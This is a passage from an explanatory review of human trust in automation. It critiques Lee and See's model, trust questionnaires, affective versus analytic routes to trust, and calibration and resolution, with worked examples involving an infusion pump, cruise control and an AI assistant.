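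These results are hard to reconcile with both the levels reading and Muir's stages. If the order depends on the information people receive, a close copy of the 1996 experiment should have produced the 1996 order. Jieun Lee attributes the difference to automation becoming part of everyday life over three decades. This could well be true, but it extends "the information available" to everything a student has learned about machines, which no experimenter can control.

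The wording of the questions suggests a more mundane explanation. Operators rated dependability by saying how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", which is very nearly what it means to trust a pump, so you would expect the two ratings to agree. The wording came from the 1996 study, where faith nevertheless came out ahead at the start. But with six operators in each of those experiments and nine in Jieun Lee's, chance could easily determine which of three closely related ratings came out ahead.

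The questions also don't match the three bases well. The question on faith was about how the pump would cope with other states of the system in future, which is a forecast of performance. The question labelled "responsibility" was closer to purpose, because it was about whether the pump did the task it was designed for. In Jieun Lee's replication, responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of nine conditions. But operators answered that question together with one about whether the pump maintained the system's volume, so their answers mix purpose with performance.

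Jieun Lee's driving study shows what a better test might look like, because it varied what drivers knew in advance. After the practice drive, faith was the best predictor among drivers who had been told less, and dependability was the best among those who had been told more. This roughly fits the levels reading, except that dependability had been the best predictor in both groups before anyone had driven. The thesis also prints identical wording for the faith and dependability questions, and unless that is a printing error, comparing the two is meaningless.

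### Whose purpose?

Purpose is the hardest of the three bases to carry over from people to machines, because a machine doesn't intend anything. Lee and See reply that automation embodies its designers' intentions. This works well for cruise control in one respect, since engineers chose which roads, speeds and conditions to design for, and the driver can read about those choices in a manual. Lee and See add that purpose supports trust only if someone has communicated it.

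The reply is weaker for benevolence. If Helen trusts the car because its makers care about her safety, she is trusting the makers, and their good intentions protect her only as well as their engineering carries them out. Sometimes there is no single set of designers to trust. The Royal Majesty's receiver and autopilot came from different manufacturers, and in combination they let the ship steer by dead reckoning without anyone noticing, which neither manufacturer had intended.

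Lee and See also suggest that people may attribute motives to sophisticated machines anyway. This is psychologically plausible, but it doesn't make purpose a sound reason for trust. A driver who feels that her car is looking after her has a false belief about purpose.

### An assistant with no single job

Both meanings of purpose are difficult to apply to a general-purpose AI assistant such as ChatGPT. Helen can look up which roads her cruise control is for, but the assistant's maker encourages her to use it for tasks as different as planning a holiday, explaining a clause in her lease and writing a program. Nearly everything she asks therefore falls within the designers' intent, and she can infer almost nothing from this about whether the answer will be right.

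Describing an assistant's purpose in finer detail helps a little. A maker can offer separate modes for writing code or searching the web, and describe what each is for. But much of what people ask of an assistant has no dedicated mode. Helen then has to rely on how it has performed before, and planning a holiday well is poor evidence of how well it handles leases. She can't easily judge it by its process either, since the workings of a machine-learned system are hard to inspect. Her trust therefore rests mostly on performance, which by Lee and See's reasoning should make it fragile.

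Lucas and colleagues describe how many users trusted ChatGPT's output immediately, and only later did people find that it could invent references. The television sets would suggest the opposite for a generalist like ChatGPT, because people trusted the specialist sets more. Lucas and colleagues suggest that users trusted ChatGPT because they stood to gain so much from it, and that people commonly assume machines are perfect until they see one fail. They offer ChatGPT as an illustration and did not test this explanation. If it is correct, early trust in an assistant depends more on hope and a general belief about machines than on knowing what the assistant is for.

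Lucas and colleagues argue that users tend to assume a system was designed for their good, even when its developers had selfish or malicious purposes, and that workers should be more sceptical. They mention new workplace equipment that collects personal data without the staff realising it. They say the intentions of the employer who installs a system matter too. An assistant at work may therefore serve a developer who wants revenue and an employer who wants faster output, as well as the person typing the question.

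A company can want revenue without being malevolent, as carmakers do, and one that depends on subscriptions has a good reason to give useful answers. The maker's interests diverge from the user's on particular requests, such as when Helen asks whether she needs the more expensive version of the assistant, or which product to buy when one of the sellers is paying the maker. Lee and See's sources for purpose include a 1953 book on persuasion by Hovland, Janis and Kelley, who considered whether a speaker has a motive to lie. That question is more useful to Helen than whether the company is benevolent in general, because there can be a motive to lie about the product recommendation but not about the lease.

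Even a clear answer would tell her only part of what she needs to know, because a charity with nothing to sell could still release an assistant that misreads her lease.

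## Whether people hold the three bases apart: the measurement evidence

A driver can tell apart what her cruise control does, how it works and why engineers built it, but she may still have one general opinion of it. In that case, performance, process and purpose would be useful categories for designers, but they would not describe how people trust machines. To test this, researchers have changed the automation or the task and looked for ratings of the three bases that change separately. They have also checked whether people answer the questions about each basis consistently.

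The earliest evidence is Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurisation experiment, in which the plant's output mattered most to ratings of performance and faults to ratings of process. Lee and See make two slips in reporting this. They call one of the scales "product", presumably meaning performance, and they compare the effect of faults on process ratings with the effect on process and purpose ratings, which only makes sense if they meant performance and purpose.

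On that reading, the result is plausible. An operator can see output fall without learning anything about the controller's method, whereas a fault is a sign that the method no longer suits the plant. But faults also tend to lower output, so the two influences are hard to separate, and Lee and See mention nothing that affected purpose more than the other ratings. The experiment provides some evidence that people distinguish performance from process, but almost none about whether they distinguish purpose from either.

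### Answering an alarm and relying on its silence

Later experiments used alarms, which people can depend on in two ways. A pilot complies with an engine alarm if she checks the engine when the alarm sounds, and relies on it if she leaves the engine alone when the alarm stays quiet. Lee and See use "reliance" for both, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second.

The pilot learns to ignore the alarm after false alarms, and to check the engine even when the alarm is quiet after missed faults. Because the two errors seemed to affect different behaviour, some researchers supposed that people have one kind of trust in an alarm's signals and another in its silence. This would divide trust by what people do with the alarm rather than by what they believe about it.

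Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested the idea on 88 people who flew a simulated aircraft while an alarm system helped with a secondary task. Each person used two systems, one 90 per cent reliable and the other 60 per cent. The errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. Some worked under high risk and others under low risk. All rated the system's performance, process and purpose.

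As expected, the false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance on silence, and the miss rate did the reverse. Chancey and Handley then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Trust accounted for part of the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured no such role for trust in the effect of misses on reliance on silence. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a special kind of trust in silence.

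The individual bases mattered only in the high-risk group, where purpose mediated an effect of false alarms on compliance and process mediated an effect of false alarms on reliance on silence. The process result is odd because the false-alarm rate had no detectable overall effect on reliance on silence. An opposing effect could have cancelled the one through process, but the result is still weak evidence for a claim about what process trust does.

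It is also surprising that performance did not mediate the effect by itself, since false alarms should damage that basis most directly. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), the dissertation behind the paper, offers an explanation in which the effect ran from performance to process to purpose, and then to behaviour. Lee and See expect people to reason in this order when they start from what they have seen a machine do. However, the analysis assumed this order, and the ratings can't show which belief changed first because participants rated all three bases in the same questionnaire.

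Chancey and Handley had predicted that risk would matter, since trust requires something to lose. They add that a person must also face an obvious choice. A pilot faces one when an alarm sounds, but while it is silent she may keep flying without noticing that she is depending on anything. The result supports the earlier worry about students who rate a simulated controller for course credit. But the 88 participants were divided by both risk and type of error, which left only about 22 in each combination, so an effect that appears in one group and not in another may be due to chance.

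### When the task gets harder but the alarm stays the same

In 2018 Karpinsky and colleagues had participants keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while they watched four engine gauges. An alarm that was 70 per cent reliable helped them with the gauges. When the target was harder to control, participants rated the alarm lower on performance and process but not on purpose, although its reliability had not changed. Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, notes that they also made fewer fixations, the pauses in which the eyes take in information.

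This result fits the three bases well. A busy participant sees less of what the alarm does and may misjudge how it behaves, but she can know what it is for without watching it. Another possible explanation is that the purpose questions were less sensitive, so the ratings might have stayed the same whatever the researchers changed.

A follow-up in the same laboratory, with 40 participants, complicates the result. The experimenters warned half of them that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, a threat they did not carry out. Performance ratings were again lower under the heavier load among participants who were not warned (42.8 against 46.3), but higher among those who were (48.5 against 45.2). Neither difference was convincing alone, but there was reasonable evidence that the heavier load affected the two groups differently. Purpose ratings again showed no clear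 change. Participants didn't find the heavier load any more demanding, so something other than load may have changed their ratings.

### Looking for three factors

None of these experiments shows directly that people's answers fall into three groups. Researchers can test this with factor analysis, which finds questions that people answer alike. If nearly everyone who rates an alarm as reliable also rates it as consistent, the two questions probably measure one underlying thing, called a factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide beforehand which questions belong together and check how well the answers fit that grouping. Each question gets a loading, which is close to 1 if people answer it much as they answer the rest of its group and close to 0 if they don't.

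In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) used this method on data from 129 undergraduates who had each taken part in one of four flight-simulator experiments, including Karpinsky's. Because the students had rated the alarm more than once, the researchers used a multilevel analysis, which separates differences between people from changes in one person's answers. The questions about performance, process and purpose formed three distinct factors, as the researchers had predicted from Lee and See's model.

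The finding would be stronger if the three-factor model had been compared with a one-factor model and had fit better. Yamani and colleagues describe two versions of their analysis. In one, the three bases sit beneath an overall trust factor, and in the other they are free to correlate with each other and with the factors from a second questionnaire. Neither version treats all the questions about the three bases as measures of a single trust factor. The good fit of three factors shows that the division is compatible with the answers, but without that comparison we can't tell how much worse a single factor would have fit.

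A model with a single trust factor might have fitted Chancey and Handley's data fairly well, because people answered the whole questionnaire very consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures that consistency, was 0.97. For 13 questions, this implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between any two of them. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a synthesis of trust questionnaires, recommends average correlations between 0.15 and 0.50 and warns that an alpha above 0.95 is a sign of redundant questions. People may well distinguish the three bases and still have a general opinion that affects all their answers. Some of the consistency may also come from the experiment, since a person who moves from a 90 per cent reliable system to a 60 per cent one has reason to lower every rating.

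Factor analysis also doesn't show how the bases are related to trust. Marks in several school subjects may all reflect one ability and so tend to rise together, which makes them signs of what Razin and Feigh call a reflective construct. The cost of living is a formative construct, made up of the prices of food, rent and fuel, which don't have to rise together. A model with an overall factor above the three bases treats trust as reflective, with the bases as signs of it. Lee and See's account is closer to a formative one, because beliefs about performance, process and purpose produce trust, and a person could think well of a machine's record and badly of its purpose. Factor analysis can therefore support the claim that people distinguish the bases without showing that trust is built from them.

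### What the questions ask

The factors also depend on the questions, which predate the model. Madsen and Gregor published the original questionnaire in 2000, after experienced computer users had suggested what affected their trust in computers. It had five dimensions: reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Chancey and Handley used three of them, renaming reliability as performance, understandability as process and faith as purpose. Yamani and colleagues therefore confirmed only that students answer questions about reliability, understandability and faith differently. Factor loadings can't show whether these are Lee and See's three bases, because that depends on what the questions mean.

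Reliability is a fair match for performance, but it is doubtful that understandability matches process or that faith matches purpose. Helen could rate her cruise control as highly understandable and still think its method is wrong for a stationary queue. Yamani and colleagues describe faith as trust in an agent regardless of its past behaviour, and a person can have plenty of that without knowing why someone built the machine.

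It would be useful to ask the same people the faith questions and Körber's questions about the developers' intentions. If faith correlated more strongly with beliefs about those intentions than with beliefs about reliability, there would be better reason to call it "purpose". A weak correlation with beliefs about intentions would suggest that researchers have been using "purpose" for two different beliefs.

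The experiments gave participants little basis for beliefs about the alarm's process or purpose. All the data came from one laboratory at Old Dominion University, where students used the same simple alarm. Yamani and colleagues point out that its failures were random, whereas a real failure has a cause that an operator might discover. Students could count the false alarms, but there was no pattern to help them work out how the alarm worked. Chancey also co-wrote the 2024 analysis, so no independent group has yet run the same test on his version of the questionnaire with a machine whose workings people can learn.

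### The mismatch with Jian's scale

The students had also completed a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, describe it as by far the most frequently used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. Jian's group started from words that people associated with trust and distrust, not from a theory. They had people judge how similar the words were and turned the resulting clusters into 12 statements, seven about trust and five about distrust.

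Yamani and colleagues found only a weak relationship between overall trust on this scale and on the three-basis questionnaire, largely because the distrust statements did not predict performance, process or purpose. The trust statements predicted all three, with small to medium effects.

The choice of questionnaire changed what the four experiments appeared to show:

| What the experimenters changed | Three-basis questionnaire | Jian's scale |
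|---|---|---|
| Harder tracking (Karpinsky) | Lower trust | Lower trust |
| Priority given to tracking | Load no longer affected performance ratings | No such effect |
| Three tasks at once instead of two | No difference | Higher trust with three |
| Harder tracking, with radio interruptions | Lower trust | No difference |

Yamani and colleagues conclude that researchers should not build an argument on Lee and See's theory and then measure trust with Jian's scale. They are right about any claim that concerns a particular basis. The usual score averages all 12 statements after reversing the five about distrust, so more than 40 per cent of it comes from statements with no detectable link to the bases. But their conclusion is too broad for studies that only measure whether people trust a system more or less, particularly if the researchers report the seven trust statements separately. A weak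 correlation also doesn't show which questionnaire measures trust better. The three-basis questionnaire follows Lee and See's headings more closely, but this is less of an advantage if its questions about faith and understandability don't measure what they are meant to.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the validity of Jian's scale. In the study, 270 Americans read short descriptions of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed well or badly. Another 270 read about systems that differed in integrity, meaning whether they operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. Poor performance and poor integrity each lowered trust scores sharply. A company could tell from such a fall in its single score that it had a problem, but not whether to fix the product's accuracy or its treatment of customers.

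Razin and Feigh are more optimistic about the field. They compared the best-validated questionnaires, matched up their terms and pooled the statistical models from studies that had used them. They concluded that researchers are approaching a consensus on how trust in technology is structured, and they suppose that the questionnaires capture different facets of a common psychological model. That could be true even of two weakly related scales, but researchers then couldn't treat a result from one as a result from the other. The comparison by Yamani and colleagues is more direct evidence about these two scales because the same people answered both.

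### Distrust as a separate attitude

Jian's group regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because people's ratings of the two were strongly negatively correlated. In 2008 Spain and colleagues found two factors instead, and Yamani and colleagues found the same. More recently, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people interactions with AI, either a self-driving car or a chatbot, some trustworthy and some not. Jian's scale fitted the answers tolerably only when the researchers removed some statements and treated trust and distrust as separate factors. An eight-item AI trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues, with only one negative statement, measured trust well.

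The exploratory analysis in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also produced two factors, with one statement belonging partly to each. The paper nevertheless averaged all 12 statements into one score, which had an alpha of 0.94. The high alpha does little to justify the single score because, as Razin and Feigh explain, alpha assumes that the questions measure a single factor, so it can't be used to prove that they do.

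The second factor may partly reflect how the statements are worded. Jian's distrust statements are all negative and the trust statements all positive. Some people agree too readily with whatever they read, or answer negative statements carelessly, and either habit could make the negative statements appear to measure a separate attitude. Researchers could check this by adding negatively worded statements about trust and positively worded ones about the absence of distrust.

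I suspect grammar is not the whole explanation, since one of Jian's statements is "The system is deceptive".

That is an accusation about intent, and it is hard to know what a student would mean by it when rating an engine alarm. It makes more sense for a chatbot. Helen may have good grounds to trust her assistant's performance on the lease and to distrust its purpose when it recommends a product. If her answers were averaged, her score could match that of someone who has barely used the assistant and has no strong opinion of it.

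## Analytic, analogical and affective routes to trust

Lee and See describe three routes by which people form trust from information. On the analytic route, a person reasons about evidence. On the analogical route, she judges the automation by its category, by a rule or by its reputation. On the affective route, she responds emotionally. Two nurses can therefore give the same alarm the same low trust score for different reasons, one because she has counted its mistakes and the other because she has never liked it.

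### One alarm log, three readings

Grace, a nurse on night shift, programs an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. An alarm sounds if the dose looks too high. According to the ward's log, two of last month's 20 alarms caught a real mistake and the other 18 were false.

Grace can take the analytic route by using the log to estimate that an alarm has about a 1 in 10 chance of being genuine. Suppose she would spend 500 minutes to prevent one overdose. Answering an alarm is then worth 0.1 × 500 = 50 minutes on average, and checking takes only two, so she should check even though she expects to find nothing wrong. Lee and See trace this route to theories of rational choice, in which people learn the probabilities of different outcomes and trust accordingly. They think such theories help show how much trust is justified but describe poorly how people come to trust, because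 experts seldom calculate or compare every option.

Grace could also read the log and, without making an estimate, class the pump with other devices that give false alarms, like the bed sensors that go off whenever a patient turns over. "Analogical" is a slightly misleading name for this route, since Lee and See include rules and reputations as well as resemblances. A hospital policy that two nurses must check every red alarm would count, and so would a colleague's remark that the new pumps are excellent. Grace might also trust the pump because engineers approved it. Lee and See cite research suggesting that people trust engineers because of the profession's training and regulation, regardless of a particular engineer's skill.

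Judging by category takes little effort, but the resulting trust can collapse when the situation no longer fits the category. If the pump's reputation comes from adult wards, it may mean little when Grace has to treat a small child.

The log could also affect her through feeling. One of the two genuine alarms involved a patient she had looked after for weeks, and the entry brings back the dread of that night. The next time the alarm sounds, she feels that dread before she thinks about the odds. Lee and See argue that emotions alert people when something violates their expectations and help them direct limited attention. Feelings can therefore guide Grace when no rule applies and she has no time to calculate.

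Lee and See compare two of the routes with Jens Rasmussen's 1983 account of skilled work. The analytic route corresponds to knowledge-based performance, in which people use a mental model of a system to form and evaluate plans, as Grace does if she works out why the pump might have flagged this dose. The analogical route corresponds to rule-based behaviour, which pairs a condition with an action, such as a red alarm with a call to a second nurse. Rasmussen also described skill-based behaviour, practised actions that need little conscious control, but Lee and See don't match it to feeling, so the comparison doesn't support the affective route, which they consider most important.

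### What colleagues say about an alarm

Lee and See's best example of reputation affecting how people respond to automation is a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller. False alarms usually slow people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect, even though the alarm had not improved.

It is less clear that the gossip worked through the analogical route, because a remark about a false-alarm rate is also evidence that Grace can use analytically. If a colleague tells her that half the pump's alarms are genuine, she can replace 0.1 with 0.5 in her calculation, which raises the value of answering an alarm from 50 minutes to 250. She would be reasoning correctly from a false premise. A better test of reputation would use gossip with no information about accuracy, but such gossip is hard to invent, since even "the best hospitals use this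 pump" is weak evidence that the pump works.

People can also use probabilities without weighing gains and losses as rational-choice theories assume. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, studied 138 students and found that about 90 per cent of them matched their response rate to the expected probability that an alarm was true. A student who expected 60 per cent of alarms to be true would answer roughly 60 per cent of them. But if the alarms all look alike and each takes the same effort to check, it is worth answering either all of them or none. Matching takes the probability into account, but it is closer to a rule of thumb than to an expected-value calculation. An experimenter who saw only that the students' responses followed the evidence might wrongly conclude that they had used the analytic route.

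### The claim that feeling dominates

Lee and See's most distinctive claim about the routes is that they are unequal. They argue that trust is ultimately an affective response, and that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. They cite a 2001 review by Loewenstein and colleagues for this imbalance. Grace's dread might lead her to put the chance of a genuine alarm at 1 in 3, while rereading the 18 false alarms would do little to calm her. In the caption to their diagram, Lee and See extend the imbalance to the analogical route, but give no source. Dread might also lead Grace to class the pump with life-support machines instead of bed sensors.

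Much of Lee and See's other evidence concerns the weaker claim that feeling plays some part in trust. They describe a 2002 study in which Rilling and colleagues measured brain activity during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Two brain regions became active after people cooperated with each other, but only one did after people cooperated with a computer. Lee and See suggest that this activity may reflect trust and goodwill. If it does, part of that response is missing when the partner is a machine.

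Lee and See also mention that Zuboff's mill operator felt uneasy away from his boiler and furnace. This fits the affective route, but he had lost evidence as well as comfort, so a purely analytic operator would also have had reason to be uneasy.

### The gambling experiments

Lee and See's evidence that feelings guide decisions comes mainly from work by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues. Their somatic marker hypothesis holds that people learn to associate bodily reactions with the likely outcomes of their choices. When someone considers a choice, the reaction acts as a warning or an encouragement.

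Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe the card game they used to study this. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Every card pays $100 in two decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a loss. Over ten cards, a player wins $1,000 and loses $1,250 from a $100 deck, but wins $500 and loses only $250 from a $50 deck, so the $50 decks are the better choice.

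In their 1997 experiment, they recorded skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, in the five seconds before each choice. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and every 10 cards after that, to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it. Healthy players reportedly began to sweat more before choosing from the bad decks, and to prefer the good ones, before they could say which decks were which. On average they had a hunch by about the 50th card and could explain it by about the 80th. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in emotion, did not show this anticipatory sweating and kept choosing badly, even when they could say which decks were bad.

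Lee and See concluded that emotional reactions may be a critical element of trust and of the decision to rely on automation. But the decks of cards in the 1997 study did not act on the player's behalf, and its questions did not ask about trust. Even if the results were secure, applying them to a nurse using a pump would require a further inference.

### What the players knew

A few months after Lee and See's review appeared, Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged the results in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. They argued that the 1997 questions were not sensitive enough, because someone asked to describe everything she knows about a game may leave out a suspicion she isn't sure of.

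Maia and McClelland had 20 students play the card game with the original questions and another 20 play it with a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one. The researchers also judged each choice by what that player had seen so far, because the $100 decks look better at the start. One of them pays out nine times before its first loss, which is $1,250.

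With the original questions, they reproduced the 1997 experiment's statistically significant findings about players' choices. With the detailed questionnaire, most players could identify a good deck at every interruption, including the first. Players reported the good strategy more reliably than they followed it, perhaps because some were still exploring or taking risks. When players chose well, they could nearly always report knowledge that would justify the choice.

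Maia and McClelland also questioned the physical evidence. In the original game, the bad decks also have the largest swings between winning and losing. When Tomb and colleagues gave the good decks the largest swings in 2002, players sweated more before choosing from those decks but still preferred them, so the sweating may have been a response to uncertainty. Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the $100 decks no longer looked attractive at first, and the patients then did about as well as healthy players. In the original game, the patients may have had trouble giving up a choice that had once paid off.

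Maia and McClelland accepted that none of this proved the hypothesis wrong, since a player may know which deck is best and still choose it for another reason. Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis never required people to be ignorant, because it holds that emotional signals help people act well whether or not they know what to do. Its main support comes from patients who know what to do but still act badly. They added that abandoning a losing habit needs an emotional "stop" signal. This defends the hypothesis, but a failure to change decks now fits both explanations equally well and so can't help decide between them.

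Maia and McClelland had not measured skin conductance, so their players could still have had bodily warnings before they had knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both skin conductance and knowledge in 32 people playing for real money. Most knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before that point, they sweated no differently before good choices than before bad ones. Fernie and Tunney also note that the difference between decks reported in 1997 was not statistically significant.

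Players who later showed knowledge of the decks had stronger emotional reactions to losses from the bad decks even before they had that knowledge. The losses in those decks are larger, however, so this may only show that losing more money feels worse. Other studies give more support to a separate role for emotion. Fernie and Tunney describe a 2009 experiment by Guillaume and colleagues in which better play was associated with both greater knowledge and a larger difference in anticipatory sweating, but the knowledge and the sweating were unrelated.

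The idea that feelings guide people before they know why is therefore much less well supported than it seemed to Lee and See. Most of their model doesn't depend on it, including the three bases of trust and the link from trust to reliance. Grace's dread can affect what she does even if she knows exactly which patient caused it. But in that case her knowledge produces the feeling, and Lee and See consider this direction of influence weaker. The gambling experiments didn't test whether it is, because they didn't compare the effect of feelings on knowledge with the effect of knowledge on feelings.

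### Mood and liking

Experiments with automation provide more direct evidence. In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, Merritt (2011) showed participants video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then had them screen X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated system. At five points, she measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the system, and how accurate they thought the system was and how accurate they thought they were themselves.

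Happier participants trusted and liked the system more throughout the task. Of these measures, only liking significantly predicted reliance early on, while trust became a predictor later. Beliefs about accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point.

The effect of mood is good evidence for the affective route because a video clip contains no information about an X-ray system. The finding on accuracy is only weak evidence against the analytic route because, in Lee and See's model, beliefs affect reliance through trust rather than directly. Merritt's trust questionnaire may also have captured some of those beliefs. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such questionnaires, Merritt's six items cover ability and benevolence as well as trust in general.

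The early effect of liking is harder to fit into the model. Lee and See already treat trust as an attitude that includes feeling, but liking predicted reliance at a stage when trust did not. Grace might use a pump because she finds it pleasant to work with, before she has much of an opinion on whether it will help her. Her feeling would then influence her reliance on the pump without first changing her trust in it.

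*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* found a similar early effect in a later experiment. Participants screening X-rays received advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many ignored both. Among those who used advice, people who liked the aid more than the supposed person came to rely on it more during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to reliance.

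Drzakowski let 253 undergraduates choose whether to use an automatic screener while they searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. Trust in the screener and feelings about it both had significant effects on whether they used it and whether they monitored it. But the feelings were about the screener itself, so they may have come from seeing it find knives, a problem that Merritt's video clips avoid.

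Studies have not always found that mood affects trust. *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* changed participants' emotions but found no significant relationship between those emotions and either trust in an automated aid or reliance on it. Participants' general tendency to trust strongly predicted their initial trust. Mood may matter only for some emotions or some tasks, so a nurse in a good mood won't necessarily trust her pump more. Merritt suggested that putting people in a good mood could make them like a new system more. That would help if nurses were avoiding a good pump, but it would also make them like a bad one more.

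### When people can't say why they trust

If feelings and associations influence trust, people may not know where their trust comes from. In *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) examined how trust in an automated system depends on implicit attitudes towards automation. Researchers usually measure such attitudes indirectly, for example by timing people as they pair words for machines with pleasant or unpleasant words. Merritt and colleagues concluded that users may be unable to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do, and that researchers may need both implicit and explicit measures to explain that trust.

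An indirect measure can add to what a questionnaire predicts, but this does not show that the person has no access to the reason. In the gambling studies, players seemed not to know why they were choosing well until Maia and McClelland asked better questions. Grace might also not mention the bed sensors when asked why she distrusts the pump, but recognise their influence at once if asked about other alarms on the ward.

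It is also unclear which route an implicit measure reflects. A quick pairing of "machine" with "bad" could come from a gut feeling or from a learned category. *Implicit?*, a review of attitude research, distinguishes several meanings of the word, including "automatic" and "driven by gut reactions", and recommends that researchers stop using it because its meanings are easily confused.

Implicit and explicit measures of trust can also disagree. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, found a weak negative relationship between them among 53 people asked about robots. The measures may capture different attitudes, or at least one may be too noisy to capture much.

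### The wording of an answer

The routes are particularly hard to tell apart when a machine communicates in sentences. Lee and See describe research by Nass and Lee in which a computer that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and one that used phrases such as "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive users. The appeal therefore depended partly on how well the wording matched the user's personality, which has nothing to do with whether the advice is right.

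An AI assistant's answers have this kind of tone on any subject. Suppose Helen asks an assistant whether her lease allows her to sublet, and it replies that the lease clearly does. She may feel reassured, or she may trust the answer as she would a solicitor's because it sounds like one. She could also treat "clearly" as evidence, which is reasonable if the assistant hedges when it is likely to be wrong. Fluent prose can affect trust in similar ways, since well-written advice is pleasant to read and, when a person wrote it, the writer is often educated.

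To test whether tone changes trust independently of accuracy, an experimenter would have to vary the two separately, making some of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones confident, and the rest hesitant. If readers still trusted the confident answers more, they would be responding to something other than accuracy. The experimenter would also need to tell readers that tone was uninformative, or let them learn this with practice. Otherwise, readers might be making a sensible inference that fails only in this experiment, since people outside the laboratory who sound sure sometimes have good reason to be.

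### Can experiments separate the routes?

Experimenters can fairly easily change the input to each route. They can show Grace a different alarm log, tell her that a different manufacturer made the pump, or play her a cheerful film before her shift. It is harder to keep each change from affecting the other routes. A manufacturer's name may alter her estimate of the pump's accuracy, and a worrying log may frighten her.

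Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, propose using physiological signals to predict when people will intervene in what automation is doing, partly because trust ratings predict it badly. Such signals might well be useful for prediction, but a bodily reaction can't be read directly as distrust, let alone attributed to one of the three routes. In one card game, for example, players sweated more before choosing good decks.

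Maia and McClelland suggest a more promising method for the gambling task, in which players also do a second task that occupies their working memory. The same method could work for trust. Nurses in a simulator would judge a pump's alarm while remembering a string of digits. If this reduced the influence of the alarm log on their trust, but not that of the manufacturer's name or the film, the analytic route would seem separable from the other two. The extra task would be less useful for separating the analogical route from the affective one, since Lee and See expect both to need little effort.

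Even then, the claim that feeling dominates would be hard to test. An experimenter could compare how far a film shifts nurses' estimates of the pump's accuracy with how far a change in the log shifts their feelings. But the result would depend on how sad the film was and how much the log changed. Feeling would look dominant if the film was very sad and the log only slightly worse. Lee and See don't specify how strong a feeling is equivalent to a given amount of evidence, so the comparison wouldn't show which one dominates.

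## Calibration, resolution and specificity

People's trust in automation may not match what it can do, whether that trust comes from evidence, reputation or feeling. Lee and See use three terms to describe the match. Calibration is how closely a person's trust corresponds to the automation's capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or mode, or to a particular time and situation.

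### The diagram

A diagram in the 2004 paper illustrates calibration and resolution. Capability runs along the horizontal axis and trust up the vertical one, and a diagonal line marks the points where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent undertrust, which may lead to disuse. The diagram shows resolution by projecting a range of capability onto the trust axis. The resulting range of trust is just as wide when resolution is good but narrow when it is poor, in which case a large change in the machine's capability barely changes how much the person trusts it.

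Specificity doesn't appear in the diagram because it concerns what a point represents, such as whether it describes a whole system or one mode, and whether it covers this minute or the past year.

The diagram's axes have no units, and Lee and See give no formula. One way to reconstruct their idea is to define calibration error as trust minus capability, so that a positive number means overtrust. Resolution is then the slope of trust on capability, or how many points trust rises for each extra point of capability. A slope of 1 matches good resolution in the diagram, and a slope of 0 means that trust does not change with capability. The slope can also exceed 1 if trust changes more than capability does, but the paper has no name for that. Lucas and colleagues similarly describe calibrated trust as the difference between believed and actual trustworthiness. Strictly, that difference is the calibration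 error, and trust is calibrated when it is zero.

### Three modes and a misleading average

Martin, an imaginary archivist, uses a program that transcribes old parish records. It has separate modes for typed pages, neat handwriting and damaged pages. Its capability in each mode is the percentage of pages it transcribes without a mistake, and Martin rates his trust in each mode from 0 to 100.

| Mode | Capability | Martin's trust | Calibration error |
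|---|---|---|---|
| Typed pages | 95 | 80 | −15 |
| Neat handwriting | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Damaged pages | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Average | 73.3 | 75 | +1.7 |

On average, Martin's trust closely matches the program's capability. But he undertrusts the program on typed pages, so he may spend afternoons checking work that is nearly all correct, and he overtrusts it on damaged pages, half of which contain a mistake. From damaged to typed pages, the program's capability rises by 45 points but his trust rises by only 10, a slope of about 0.22.

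A researcher who asked Martin a single question about the whole program would probably conclude that he was well calibrated, because the two errors nearly cancel. Averaging the absolute errors gives 11.7 points, which reveals the miscalibration.

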